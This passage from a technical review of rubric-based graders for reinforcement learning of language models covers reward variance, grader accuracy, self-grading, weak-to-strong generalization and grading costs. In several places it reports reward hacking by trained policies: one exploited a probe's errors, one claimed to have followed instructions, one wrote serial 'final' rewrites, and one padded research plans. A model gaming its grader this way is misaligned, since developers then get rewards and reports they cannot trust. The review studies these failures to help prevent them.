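Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues can construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training take arbitrarily long, and another that is nearly useless by the usual measure of accuracy but lets training succeed much faster. The inaccurate one only has to give one good answer a high score and everything else clearly lower scores.

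They also tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They treated one reward model as the truth, then made a copy that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them closer scores. The true reward rose more slowly with this copy than with learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. The advantage of the less accurate models was greatest early on. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with them and could fall as the policy began to exploit their errors.

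The theory fits the probe experiment only loosely, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. An answer gets an advantage of about 1 if it scores 0.0005 above average with the 8-billion-parameter probe, or about 0.1 above average with the generative grader. The updates therefore don't shrink as rewards bunch together, unless the rewards are exactly equal. They depend on smaller and smaller differences between scores, which are more likely to be noise, as with the nearly identical essay marks in Lin's exam. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved results when rewards were continuous and noisy.

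Creating variation artificially does not solve the problem. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates the effect of adding made-up answers with zero reward to a group whose real answers all scored 1. With four real answers and one made-up one, each real answer gets an advantage of about 0.45. This raises the probability of all four equally but does not show which is best.

Saturation could also be a symptom of reward hacking. The theory concerns the spread of rewards at the start of training, but Xie and colleagues measured it at step 800, after the policy had trained on the probe's rewards for hundreds of steps. By then the 8-billion-parameter probe gave its policy's answers an average of 1.000, while GPT-4o gave that policy 0.506 on the test prompts. One of the policy's answers repeated the label that opens an assistant's turn in a chat, and GPT-4o scored it zero. The policy seems to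 have found answers that the probe wrongly scores as perfect. The difference between the training reward and GPT-4o's score was smaller for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe (0.27) and smallest for the generative grader (0.11). These differences are approximate because the rewards and the scores come from different prompts.

The spread of rewards in the first few steps would help separate the two explanations. If the larger probe's rewards were nearly equal even then, it gave a poor training signal from the start. If they bunched together only later, hacking is more likely. The step-800 figures come from only eight groups of four answers per grader and leave out the probes on the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter models, so they can't explain the whole ranking.

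More variation in rewards does not guarantee a better policy. The generative grader's rewards varied three times as much within a group as those of the 1.7-billion-parameter probe, but the policy trained with the generative grader scored lower. Razin and colleagues likewise found that variance and accuracy together predicted the improvement in true reward better than either did alone. After one pass through the training data, the combination had a correlation of 0.94 with that improvement, compared with 0.83 for variance alone.

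Accuracy is also a crude measure because some errors matter much more than others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified policy to see which errors affect learning. An error does little harm if the policy almost never writes the answer, and usually does little harm if it leaves a poor answer with a below-average reward. Underrating a mediocre answer that the policy writes often can even help, because a moderate reward could otherwise keep the policy writing it for a long time before finding better ones. Macro-F1 doesn't account for these differences in harm. When Shang and colleagues adjusted ranking accuracy for the harm each error does, it usually predicted the trained policy's performance better, though sometimes still weakly.

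A developer can measure part of this before a full run. Sampling a few hundred groups of answers from the policy would show how widely a candidate grader spreads its rewards, and a stronger grader could then check whether the differences are real. The check is worth repeating during training and for each new policy, because the best reward model for one policy can be a bad one for another, as Razin and colleagues also prove.

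### Graders trained to write their verdicts

Most other trained rubric graders produce written verdicts. *Think-with-Rubrics* distilled an 8-billion-parameter grader from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, using 2,000 prompts from OpenRubrics, a public dataset with a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt. The grader's 93.2% accuracy measures agreement with those preferences, not with the teacher. The grader could even outscore its teacher on this test, because the researchers had discarded the teacher's judgments that contradicted the preferences.

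The test may also be easy. According to *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, by Liu and Wang (2026), the OpenRubrics method has a model compare the preferred and rejected answers and write criteria that separate them. This makes those answers easier to grade than answers the rubric writer had never seen. All the policies in *Think-with-Rubrics* also trained with the same distilled grader, so its main method scores better because the policy writes its own rubric before answering. The better scores are therefore little evidence of how much distillation helps.

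In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained a grader on human verdicts, starting from Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model from Meta that was also the policy. Experts decided whether answers met each criterion and explained why. The grader first learned to imitate these verdicts and explanations on about 5,000 prompts. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. Its F1 on new examples rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second, so a large model can evidently be a weak grader until it is trained for the task. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model without this training, scored 0.723.

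The original Maverick also failed when used as the grader in policy training. One prompt asks for a dragon-themed birthday invitation with only five exclamation points. The policy trained with the original Maverick wrote an invitation, counted its exclamation points, and then produced a series of rewrites, each presented as final. The policy trained with the fine-tuned grader wrote a single clean invitation, but used ten exclamation points. He and colleagues report that the fine-tuned grader was generally harder to exploit, but they support this with examples and give no scores for the policies trained with each grader.

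He and colleagues also added two criteria to every rubric, one against artifacts such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that break off early. They say this fully solved the problem. Two general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added to medical rubrics hardly helped. The difference may come from how the verdicts become a reward. He and colleagues give a reward of 1 if an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so an answer that fails one added criterion loses the whole reward. In a weighted list of about 26 criteria, the same failure lowers the reward very little. Self-praise is also much easier to recognise than a false medical claim.

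This all-or-nothing reward produced a score of 58.1% on their benchmark, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met. That seems to conflict with the case for varied rewards, such as the recommendation in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) to keep partial credit so that answers of different quality get different rewards. Shang and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They found that partial credit can slow learning when the policy is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones, because it settles for partly correct answers. But the benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, which favours a policy trained on the same rule.

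Liu and Wang trained a newer, smaller grader with 4 billion parameters on the output of a teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The teacher judged each answer without seeing the competing answer or knowing which one was preferred. It ranked 73.2% of 41,388 pairs in line with the known preference, reversed about 20% and tied on about 5%. They kept only the pairs it ranked correctly, which left about 60,600 judgments for training. The grader can run short Python programs to check things language models often get wrong by reading alone, such as word counts. The teacher ran one in 58.9% of the training examples.

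The reward is the number of strict rules an answer meets, plus a fraction below 1 for its average score on less strict qualities. Answers in a group can therefore get different rewards even when they all meet every strict rule. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would then magnify small differences in the quality scores, so the added fraction helps only if those scores are reliable.

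On average, the 4-billion-parameter grader chose the preferred answer more often than 8-billion-parameter graders that compare answers in pairs, and the policies trained with it scored higher. Xie and colleagues had found that one 8-billion-parameter pairwise grader, Rubric-RM, gave a readable choice on only 40% of their science pairs, while a probe always returns a number. Liu and Wang also found that greater accuracy did not reliably lead to better policies. The policy trained with the most accurate pairwise grader in their comparison wrote answers stating that they followed the instructions. Training lowered that policy's score on IFEval, a benchmark where programs check whether answers follow instructions.

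## Does the grader's own ability cap the policy?

Some of the graders in these experiments were no better at the task than the policies they trained. Zhou and colleagues' smallest grader was a copy of the policy's starting model, and the policy still nearly doubled its score. How much a policy can improve with such a grader matters most to developers of frontier models, who have no stronger model to use.

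The claim that a grader's ability caps the policy can mean three things. The first is that a policy can't learn to answer better than its grader could. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) raise a related worry in *JudgeBench*, a test of graders, that evaluating models' answers takes a stronger judge as those answers become more sophisticated. The second, narrower claim is that training stops helping once the grader can't tell the policy's better answers from its worse ones. This is close to what Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail*. The third is that even if a policy overtakes every available grader, nobody may be able to show it without human experts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

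The experiments contradict the claim about answering and mostly support the claim about telling answers apart. The claim about measurement holds when judging an answer is about as hard as writing one, but a good rubric is meant to make judging easier.

### Policies that outscore their graders

Zhou and colleagues also report how well two of their five graders answered the questions in both medical tests. The table compares each grader's score with that of the Qwen2.5-7B policy trained on its verdicts.

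| Grader | Grader's own HealthBench-500 score | Policy's HealthBench-500 score | Grader's own LLMEval-Med score | Policy's LLMEval-Med score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.4 | 45.3 | 48.0 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.9 | 48.9 | 71.5 | 60.9 |

Both policies outscored their graders on HealthBench-500, whose rubrics are like those used in training. On LLMEval-Med, the policy that graded itself also improved on its starting score, but the other policy finished 10.6 points below its grader.

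The policy trained with Qwen3-32B as the grader scored 56.4 on HealthBench-500, well above GPT-4.1's 47.9, but GPT-4.1 was not the training grader. Zhou and colleagues do not list a score for Qwen3-32B's own answers, so it is unclear whether the policy surpassed its grader. GPT-4.1 scored higher on the other medical tests, with 71.2 against 65.3 on LLMEval-Med and 92.4 against 63.5 on MedQA. The small policy had learned to write answers that meet HealthBench's criteria, but it still had much less medical knowledge than GPT-4.1.

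Still, a policy can clearly beat its grader at the task it trained on, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that the quality of a policy's eight answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and that the grader's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality. On average, the answer with the highest score is then better than the policy's average answer by

$$1.42\,\rho$$

standard deviations. A mediocre grader with a correlation of 0.5 picks an answer 0.71 standard deviations above average. Training makes such answers more likely, and the next group starts from a higher average. The grader's ability to write a good answer appears nowhere in this calculation. It matters only if it affects how well the grader can recognise one.

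Learning from a model's answers differs from learning from its verdicts. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned policies to imitate answers that GPT-4.1 had written with the rubric's help. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the HealthBench-500 score from 23.4 to 38.3. Qwen3-30B-A3B started at 46.9, almost level with GPT-4.1, and imitation lowered its score to 43.8. Training the same model on Qwen3-32B's verdicts raised its score to 61.1, slightly above OpenAI's o3 at 59.8.

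The policy's own ability seems to have limited the final score more than the grader's did. Zhou and colleagues trained twelve policies with the same method and grader, and the final scores ranged from 25.8 for the base Llama-3.1-8B, which had no instruction tuning, to 61.1, about three times the spread they got by changing the grader. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, larger policies also did better with the weak grader. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy writes, so a grader's ability to recognise an excellent answer doesn't help if the policy never writes one.

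Showing part of the rubric to the policy during training is meant to loosen that limit. To check this, Zhou and colleagues took the trained policy's test answers and compared their probability under the model before and after training. Ordinary rubric-based training made 45 answers more than twice as probable per token, while their method did so for 321. The policy trained with their method was writing many more answers that the starting model would hardly ever have written.

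### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Imitation doesn't always hold a model to its teacher's level either. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

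$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If a weak model is right 60% of the time, and a strong model reaches 70% when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on correct ones, the weak labels recover half of the 20-point gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the corresponding gap on 22 sets of language-classification tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2.

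Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the strong model already has the ability to do the task from pretraining, so the labels only have to draw it out. A later theoretical paper, *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, treats the problem as transfer learning and proves that a weak supervisor can succeed by drawing out knowledge the strong model already has.

The results were much worse on the task closest to grading, which was predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. There, the strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. On other language tasks, Burns and colleagues raised the recovered share to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor by rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. None of their methods worked in every setting.

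The strong model also copied its supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on the preference task and 15 more on language tasks, but finding the peak required the correct labels. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, the strong model would imitate the weak one perfectly and recover none of the gap.

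This resembles the rise and fall that Mahmoud and colleagues saw with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, though Burns and colleagues did no reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could make the grader's limits matter less or more. A policy doesn't have to copy its grader's judgments, so it can go beyond them. But it also generates the answers that the grader scores, so training can lead it to exploit the grader's mistakes, whereas a model trained on fixed labels is exposed only to the mistakes already in the data.

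### A frozen copy of the policy as grader

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tested self-grading against the judgment of human experts. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, and a frozen copy of the starting model graded every plan.

The training data came from published papers. Llama 4 Maverick read each paper and wrote as many as three research goals, each with 15 criteria and a reference plan. Claude Sonnet 4 cut each list to the ten best criteria and picked one goal per paper, which left 6,872 goals in machine learning. One goal is to find an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read before using a software tool. One of its criteria is that the method should decide when to stop revising by comparing successive versions of the document.

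The policy is given only the goal, while the grader also has the rubric and the reference plan. For each criterion, the grader lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan breaks, for instance by being vague, overlooking a flaw or costing more than necessary. The criterion counts as met only if this list is empty. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus a full point if the plan exceeds 750 words. Goel and colleagues had the grader list the plan's weaknesses before judging any criterion, because they had found that small models grade too leniently. This made the grader stricter and brought its verdicts closer to those of Claude Sonnet 4.

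For the final test, 25 machine-learning experts compared the trained model's plans with the starting model's on 100 new goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes per judgment. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% (±5.3 points) of judgments. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the starting model's twice. The trained model's plans had an average rating of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the starting model's.

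| Quality | Judgments that favoured the trained model (%) |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1 |
| Would lead to better results | 73.4 |
| Soundness | 72.5 |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7 |
| Feasible, without needless steps | 36.4 |

The grader was the starting model, so the policy had learned to write plans that experts preferred to the grader's own. This is better evidence against the claim about answering than any benchmark score, because human experts compared the plans and could consider anything they noticed.

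Goel and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade plans in machine learning, medicine and other sciences. Training improved the scores by 12% to 22% relative to the starting model. The trained model matched Grok 4 but scored well below GPT-5. A version trained only on medical papers also improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, so it had learned something general about planning.

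These model-graded results deserve less weight than the experts' verdicts. The three models' majority vote had a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' consensus. Claude Sonnet 4 had also helped select the criteria and training goals, so it was not an independent judge.

### Where self-grading stops helping

The policy's gains did not last as long as its self-graded score suggested. Goel and colleagues had both a frozen copy of the policy and Claude Sonnet 4 grade plans throughout training. The two graders' scores rose together until about step 120, after which the frozen copy's score kept rising and Claude's began to diverge from it.

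Scores on the seven guidelines help show what went wrong. Plans became more specific during training, and at first both graders scored them higher for it. From about step 140, only the frozen copy's scores for specificity kept improving, and the plans had begun to fill with unnecessary detail. The graders disagreed more sharply on cost and effort, where the frozen copy's scores improved while Claude's got worse. The experts agreed with Claude, judging the trained model's plans less feasible in nearly two-thirds of comparisons. The frozen copy could not recognise when a plan was needlessly complicated, and the policy learned to write complicated plans.

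The experts rated plans from step 100, a checkpoint that Goel and colleagues had chosen with the help of Claude's scores. The study therefore shows that a model's grades can produce a real improvement in a later version of that model, but not that those grades can be used to decide when to stop training. Without a stronger grader or human readers, the developers would have seen only a score that kept rising.

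In smaller tests, a better grader helped less than other choices did. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy graded itself during training, its score, the percentage of criteria its plans met according to Claude, rose from 12.0% to 21.7%. With the 30-billion-parameter model as grader, the score rose to 23.3%, but that run had twice as many training steps. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model raised the score to 29.7%, above the 24.1% for the reference plans. Maverick wrote the reference plans with access to the original paper, but Goel and colleagues found them vague. Fine-tuning the small policy to imitate them lowered its score to 3.4%.

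In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) report an even larger effect in medicine. After they trained Qwen3-32B on its own verdicts, using 4,000 of HealthBench's easier conversations, it outscored GPT-5 on HealthBench Hard. Adding a few verdicts from a teacher model further improved less capable policies, which suggests that self-grading works best for models that already grade fairly well. The training and test rubrics again came from the same benchmark, so the model may have learned little more than how to satisfy such rubrics.

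Ye and colleagues also found that the trained model had become a better grader. If that holds generally, a developer could periodically replace the frozen grader with the improved policy, and the grader's ability would no longer be a fixed limit. *StraTA* (2026) offers some support. Its agent flags its own problematic steps, and these judgments add a small bonus or penalty to the reward for completing the task. Over the first 50 training steps, the agent's accuracy at flagging problematic steps rose from 72.6% to 90.1%, with GPT-5.5 as the reference. Its F1 rose less, from 77.1% to 84.9%. Some of the accuracy gain may have come from the agent making fewer problematic steps, since "no problem" is then more often the right answer.

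Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 also critiques its own answers in training. Zhang and colleagues describe its reward as a self-critique that weighs the criteria against the model's own priors about what matters. Other methods update part of the grading system during training. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), EvoRubrics trains the rubric writer together with the policy, while Rubric-ARM and Rubric Arrow alternate between training the rubric writer and the grader.

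Updating the grader also carries a risk. A frozen grader gives the same answer the same score throughout the run, apart from random variation. If the policy grades itself, training that mistakenly rewards a habit may also teach it to score that habit highly, so its behavior and its grading can go wrong in the same direction. *StraTA* limits this risk by giving the self-judgment little weight relative to a reward for finishing the task. Tasks such as writing research plans or giving medical advice have no such outcome to check against.

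### Errors among the best answers

Zhang and colleagues' theory explains why a grader can be useful early in training and harmful later. The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalizes distance from the starting model, with a constant $\beta$ that sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, this multiplies the probability of an answer with reward 1, relative to an answer with reward 0, by about 148. Training therefore concentrates on the answers that the grader scores highest, and the grader's mistakes about those answers cause most of the harm.

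To make this exact, let an answer's quality be its rank among the starting policy's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Suppose the grader's rewards are the same numbers in a possibly different order, and write $q(u)$ for the true quality of the answers that get reward $u$. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average quality after training is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

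The distance from the starting model depends only on $\beta$, so the formula allows a fair comparison between graders. The table applies it to three invented graders. The first ranks every answer correctly, and the other two each rank half the answers in reverse order. A lower $\beta$ means training has moved the policy further. Before training, the average quality is 0.50.

| Grader | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
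|---|---|---|---|
| All answers ranked correctly | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Worse half reversed | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Better half reversed | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

A grader that confuses bad answers with terrible ones does the policy almost no harm, and none by the last column. If the grader makes the same mistakes among good answers instead, the policy improves at first, but most of the gain is lost with further training. Both graders would have the same overall accuracy on a random sample of the starting policy's answers, which is one more reason why agreement on fixed answers predicts training results so poorly.

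The theory assumes that the grader's reward depends only on an answer's quality, so two equally good answers always score the same. In practice, graders also respond to features such as length or repeated claims, and a policy can raise its reward by adding these without improving its answers. The theory therefore explains less about a policy tricking the grader than about a grader failing to tell which answers are better.

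Zhang and colleagues then tested whether better rubrics could fix errors among the best answers. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt, then compared two good answers from other models and added criteria to separate them. The researchers varied how good those answers were and how many pairs the rubric writer saw. GPT-4.1-mini graded in every run, so the grader's ability stayed the same.

Accuracy was measured separately on pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B-Base, the starting policy, and on pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. A judgment was correct if it matched GPT-4.1's preference, and a tie counted as a mistake.

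| Rubric | Accuracy on weaker answers (%) | Accuracy on stronger answers (%) | Policy's win rate in medicine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 66.2 | 40.3 | 21.7 |
| Refined with one good pair | 67.9 | 42.2 | 22.4 |
| Refined with one excellent pair | 66.7 | 45.8 | 26.5 |
| Refined with four excellent pairs | 68.9 | 49.2 | 31.4 |
| Refined with four excellent, varied pairs | 69.8 | 47.9 | 34.4 |

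With the first rubrics, the grader chose correctly on two-thirds of the weaker pairs but only two-fifths of the stronger ones. Many of the failures were probably ties, because good answers often meet the same criteria. In one medical case, two excellent answers tied until the rubric writer added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one met.

The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They follow accuracy on the stronger answers fairly closely, except that the last rubric produced the best policy even though its accuracy was slightly lower than the previous rubric's. That 1.3-point difference is too small to mean much with 1,000 prompts. In longer runs, policies trained with the first rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained with the most refined rubrics held their gains much longer before declining.

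These results support the claim that training stops helping once the grader can no longer tell better answers from worse ones, but that point depends on the rubric as well as the grader. The same small grader became more useful when the rubric told it what to look for. Some of the capability it lacked came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other strong models that produced the excellent answers, much as an answer key can supply knowledge a grader doesn't have. A developer at the frontier would have to get such answers from experts, or from its own model by giving it many attempts and more time to think.

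GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the final answers. Zhang and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues to avoid a mismatch between the preferences used in training and those used in testing. The win rates therefore measure how well the rubrics conveyed GPT-4.1's preferences to the policy. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics, rose less, from 30.0% to 35.1%.

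*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents throughout training. When a criterion gives the same result on nearly every run, a language model replaces it with a sharper one, which has to describe something visible in successful runs and rare in failed ones. On this view, the limit moves during training, because a criterion that separated the policy's early answers may be useless once the policy always meets it.

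### Judges weaker than the model they judge

When a policy is more accurate than every available grader, measuring its progress with one of them can rank a better model below a worse one, as Dorner and colleagues show for questions with two possible answers. For example, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 such questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct. Model A therefore scores 95, while model B scores only 85 despite being more accurate.

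Dorner and colleagues prove that this happens for any set of models that are right wherever the judge is right. They also graded ten leading models using answers from Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order. If we know only how often the judge agrees with the truth, that rate would have to exceed 99% to guarantee the right order for models a couple of points apart.

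The usual remedy is to collect some correct labels, measure the judge's average error on them, and subtract it from the judge's score on a much larger sample. This removes the bias, but its value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two. Dorner and colleagues prove that even an unlimited supply of free verdicts can't make the correct labels worth more than

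$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number. Their main theorem adds that if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its task, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The judge can then at best double the value of the correct labels.

The limit comes from how rarely the model fails. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 95% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones. If the model it judges is right half the time, the judge makes 100 correct labels worth up to 526. If the model is right 97% of the time, they become worth only about 150, because most of the answers the judge marks wrong are actually correct. In tests on MMLU and a chatbot benchmark, judges such as GPT-4 less than doubled the value of the correct labels, except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

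Under the theorem, researchers can still show gains beyond the judge's level, but they need at least half as many correct labels as they would with no judge. The theorem applies when the labelled examples are a random sample and the method assumes nothing in advance about the judge's error rates. Later work such as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate, and can let them vary between kinds of output.

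For rubrics, the most important condition of the factor-of-two limit is that judging must be about as hard as answering. Dorner and colleagues say that larger savings are possible when evaluation is much easier than the task, which is often the case with rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained medical policy met fewer than a third of its criteria, while their two training graders each agreed with the frontier panel on more than 80% of verdicts. Both graders were far better at checking criteria than the policy was at meeting them, so the limit doesn't apply. If we treat the panel's verdicts as correct and each criterion as a separate sample, the graders' error rates give savings factors of about 2.9 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.6 for GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, which still falls short of two.

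A grader can therefore help show that a policy meets more criteria than the grader would. GPT-4.1 did so when it scored a 7-billion-parameter policy's answers above its own. But the estimate covers only the rubric's criteria. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, frontier models judging without the rubric often preferred the untrained policy, and correcting for errors on individual criteria would not have revealed that.

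To find out whether the answers are better overall, a developer needs a judge that can assess them without the rubric, and the theorem's condition may then hold again. Goel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as this judge during development. They used human experts only once, at the end, to compare two models, which took 225 hours of expert time. They note that the developers of a frontier model would have no stronger model to use as a judge, so they would also need human experts for the earlier steps, including deciding when to stop training.

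## What grading costs and how training graders are chosen

Human experts can't grade every answer in a training run, and a run needs so many verdicts that even a frontier model is hard to afford. In a medical training run by Zhou and colleagues, the policy generated 8 answers to each of 64 prompts at every step. The rubrics averaged 11.5 criteria, and the grader judged each criterion in a separate call, so one step took 5,888 calls (64 × 8 × 11.5).

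### Grading time

The policy ran on one machine with eight H200 processors, and the grader, Qwen3-32B, ran on a second machine. Each step took 115 seconds, with 40 for writing the answers, 60 for grading them and 15 for updating the policy. Only one machine ran at a time, so each was idle for about half the step.

One remedy is to send each answer to the grader as soon as the policy finishes it. Grading then overlaps with writing, and the slower of the two sets the pace:

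$$T_{\text{step}} = \max(T_{\text{write}},\, T_{\text{grade}}) + T_{\text{update}}$$

Another is a lighter grader. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs only 18 seconds per step. The table combines the two remedies, in seconds per step.

| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Grading after writing | 115 | 73 |
| Grading during writing | 75 | 55 |

The overlapped times come from the formula. A real run would be slightly slower, because the last answers still need grading after the policy has written them.

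Overlapping would cut the full run of about 350 steps from 11.2 hours to 7.3 without changing any rewards. Switching to the lighter grader as well would save another two hours, but this isn't worthwhile because the policy trained with it scored 7.5 points lower on HealthBench-500.

The lighter grader is also faster than it needs to be. Once grading takes less than 40 seconds, speeding it up further saves no time, because the step is limited by how long the policy takes to write. If a second grading machine halved Qwen3-32B's time to 30 seconds, the step would also take 55 seconds, with no loss of accuracy. For a similar reason, the 1.7-billion-parameter probe described earlier cut grading time more than tenfold but shortened its run by only a fifth.

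Grading through a commercial service can take much longer. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 as the grader, with about 7,700 calls per medical training step. Grading took 1,451 of the 2,274 seconds in a typical step. They allowed only eight requests at a time, which probably explains much of the delay.

### The price of one run

Zhou and colleagues' run went through 4,500 prompts five times, which required about 2.07 million verdicts. They ran the grader on their own hardware, but current token prices give a rough idea of what a commercial service would charge for the same verdicts.

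Doubleword, which hosts open models, charges $0.14 per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens for the small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at its fastest tier. The frontier model, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The estimate assumes no discount for repeated text and 1,137 input tokens per call, the average that Yazdani and colleagues measured for medical verdicts. Their grader replied with a single word, about 6 tokens. The last row assumes each extra criterion adds 40 tokens to a call.

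| How the grader works | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion per call, verdict only | $340 | $19,300 |
| One criterion per call, 100-token explanation | $540 | $27,100 |
| One criterion per call, 1,000 tokens of reasoning | $2,400 | $101,600 |
| Whole rubric per call, verdicts only | $50 | $2,700 |

With one-word verdicts, the frontier grader costs about 56 times as much as the small one. The small model's price depends on the host. SiliconFlow's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* page lists $0.20 and $1.60, which would raise the first figure to $490.

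For comparison, writing the answers and updating the policy takes about 43 processor-hours over the run. At an assumed $5 per processor-hour, that would be around $215, so even the small grader would cost more than the rest of the training.

How a developer sets up the grader can matter as much as which model they choose. Putting the whole rubric in one call makes grading with Fable about seven times cheaper, because the grader reads each answer once rather than 11.5 times. But in Pan and colleagues' test, grading whole rubrics made GPT-4.1 less accurate than a much smaller model judging one criterion at a time. Discounts for repeated text could make separate calls cheaper without that loss of accuracy.

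Medical advice is also cheap to grade compared with agents' work. The coding records in Peng and colleagues' test averaged 49,400 tokens. At Fable's price, reading one costs about 40 cents per criterion, against less than one cent for a medical answer. This expense makes a small grader most tempting for coding records, but using one does the most damage there because large graders had their clearest advantage in accuracy on these records.

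The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, grading this run as well as Fable does would cost $1,500 in a year and $340, the small model's current cost, in about 19 months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found declines between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, at which rate reaching $340 would take about 21 to 30 months.

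These estimates are for a fixed level of ability. The price of the best available model falls much more slowly, and Fable 5.2 costs only 20% less per token than its predecessor. Developers therefore get most of the savings if they need only the accuracy that a frontier model had last year, but little if they insist on the latest frontier model as the grader.

### Five candidates for one job

To choose a training grader in October 2026, Ryu and colleagues had five candidates judge 40 answers that the untrained policy gave to medical prompts. They used the majority judgment of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the reference. Since they planned to compare several kinds of reward, they tested five kinds of judgment: whether an answer meets a criterion, which of two answers is better overall, whether a sentence is necessary, whether it is factually correct, and where to set a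 threshold that their own reward uses. The table gives each candidate's correlation with the reference.

| Judgment | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion met | 0.591 | 0.639 | 0.606 | 0.735 | 0.719 |
| Better answer | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.825 | 0.849 | 0.853 |
| Sentence necessary | 0.348 | 0.447 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.534 |
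| Sentence correct | 0.350 | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.542 | 0.703 |
| Threshold | 0.679 | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.780 | 0.760 |
| Average | 0.553 | 0.644 | 0.672 | 0.696 | 0.714 |

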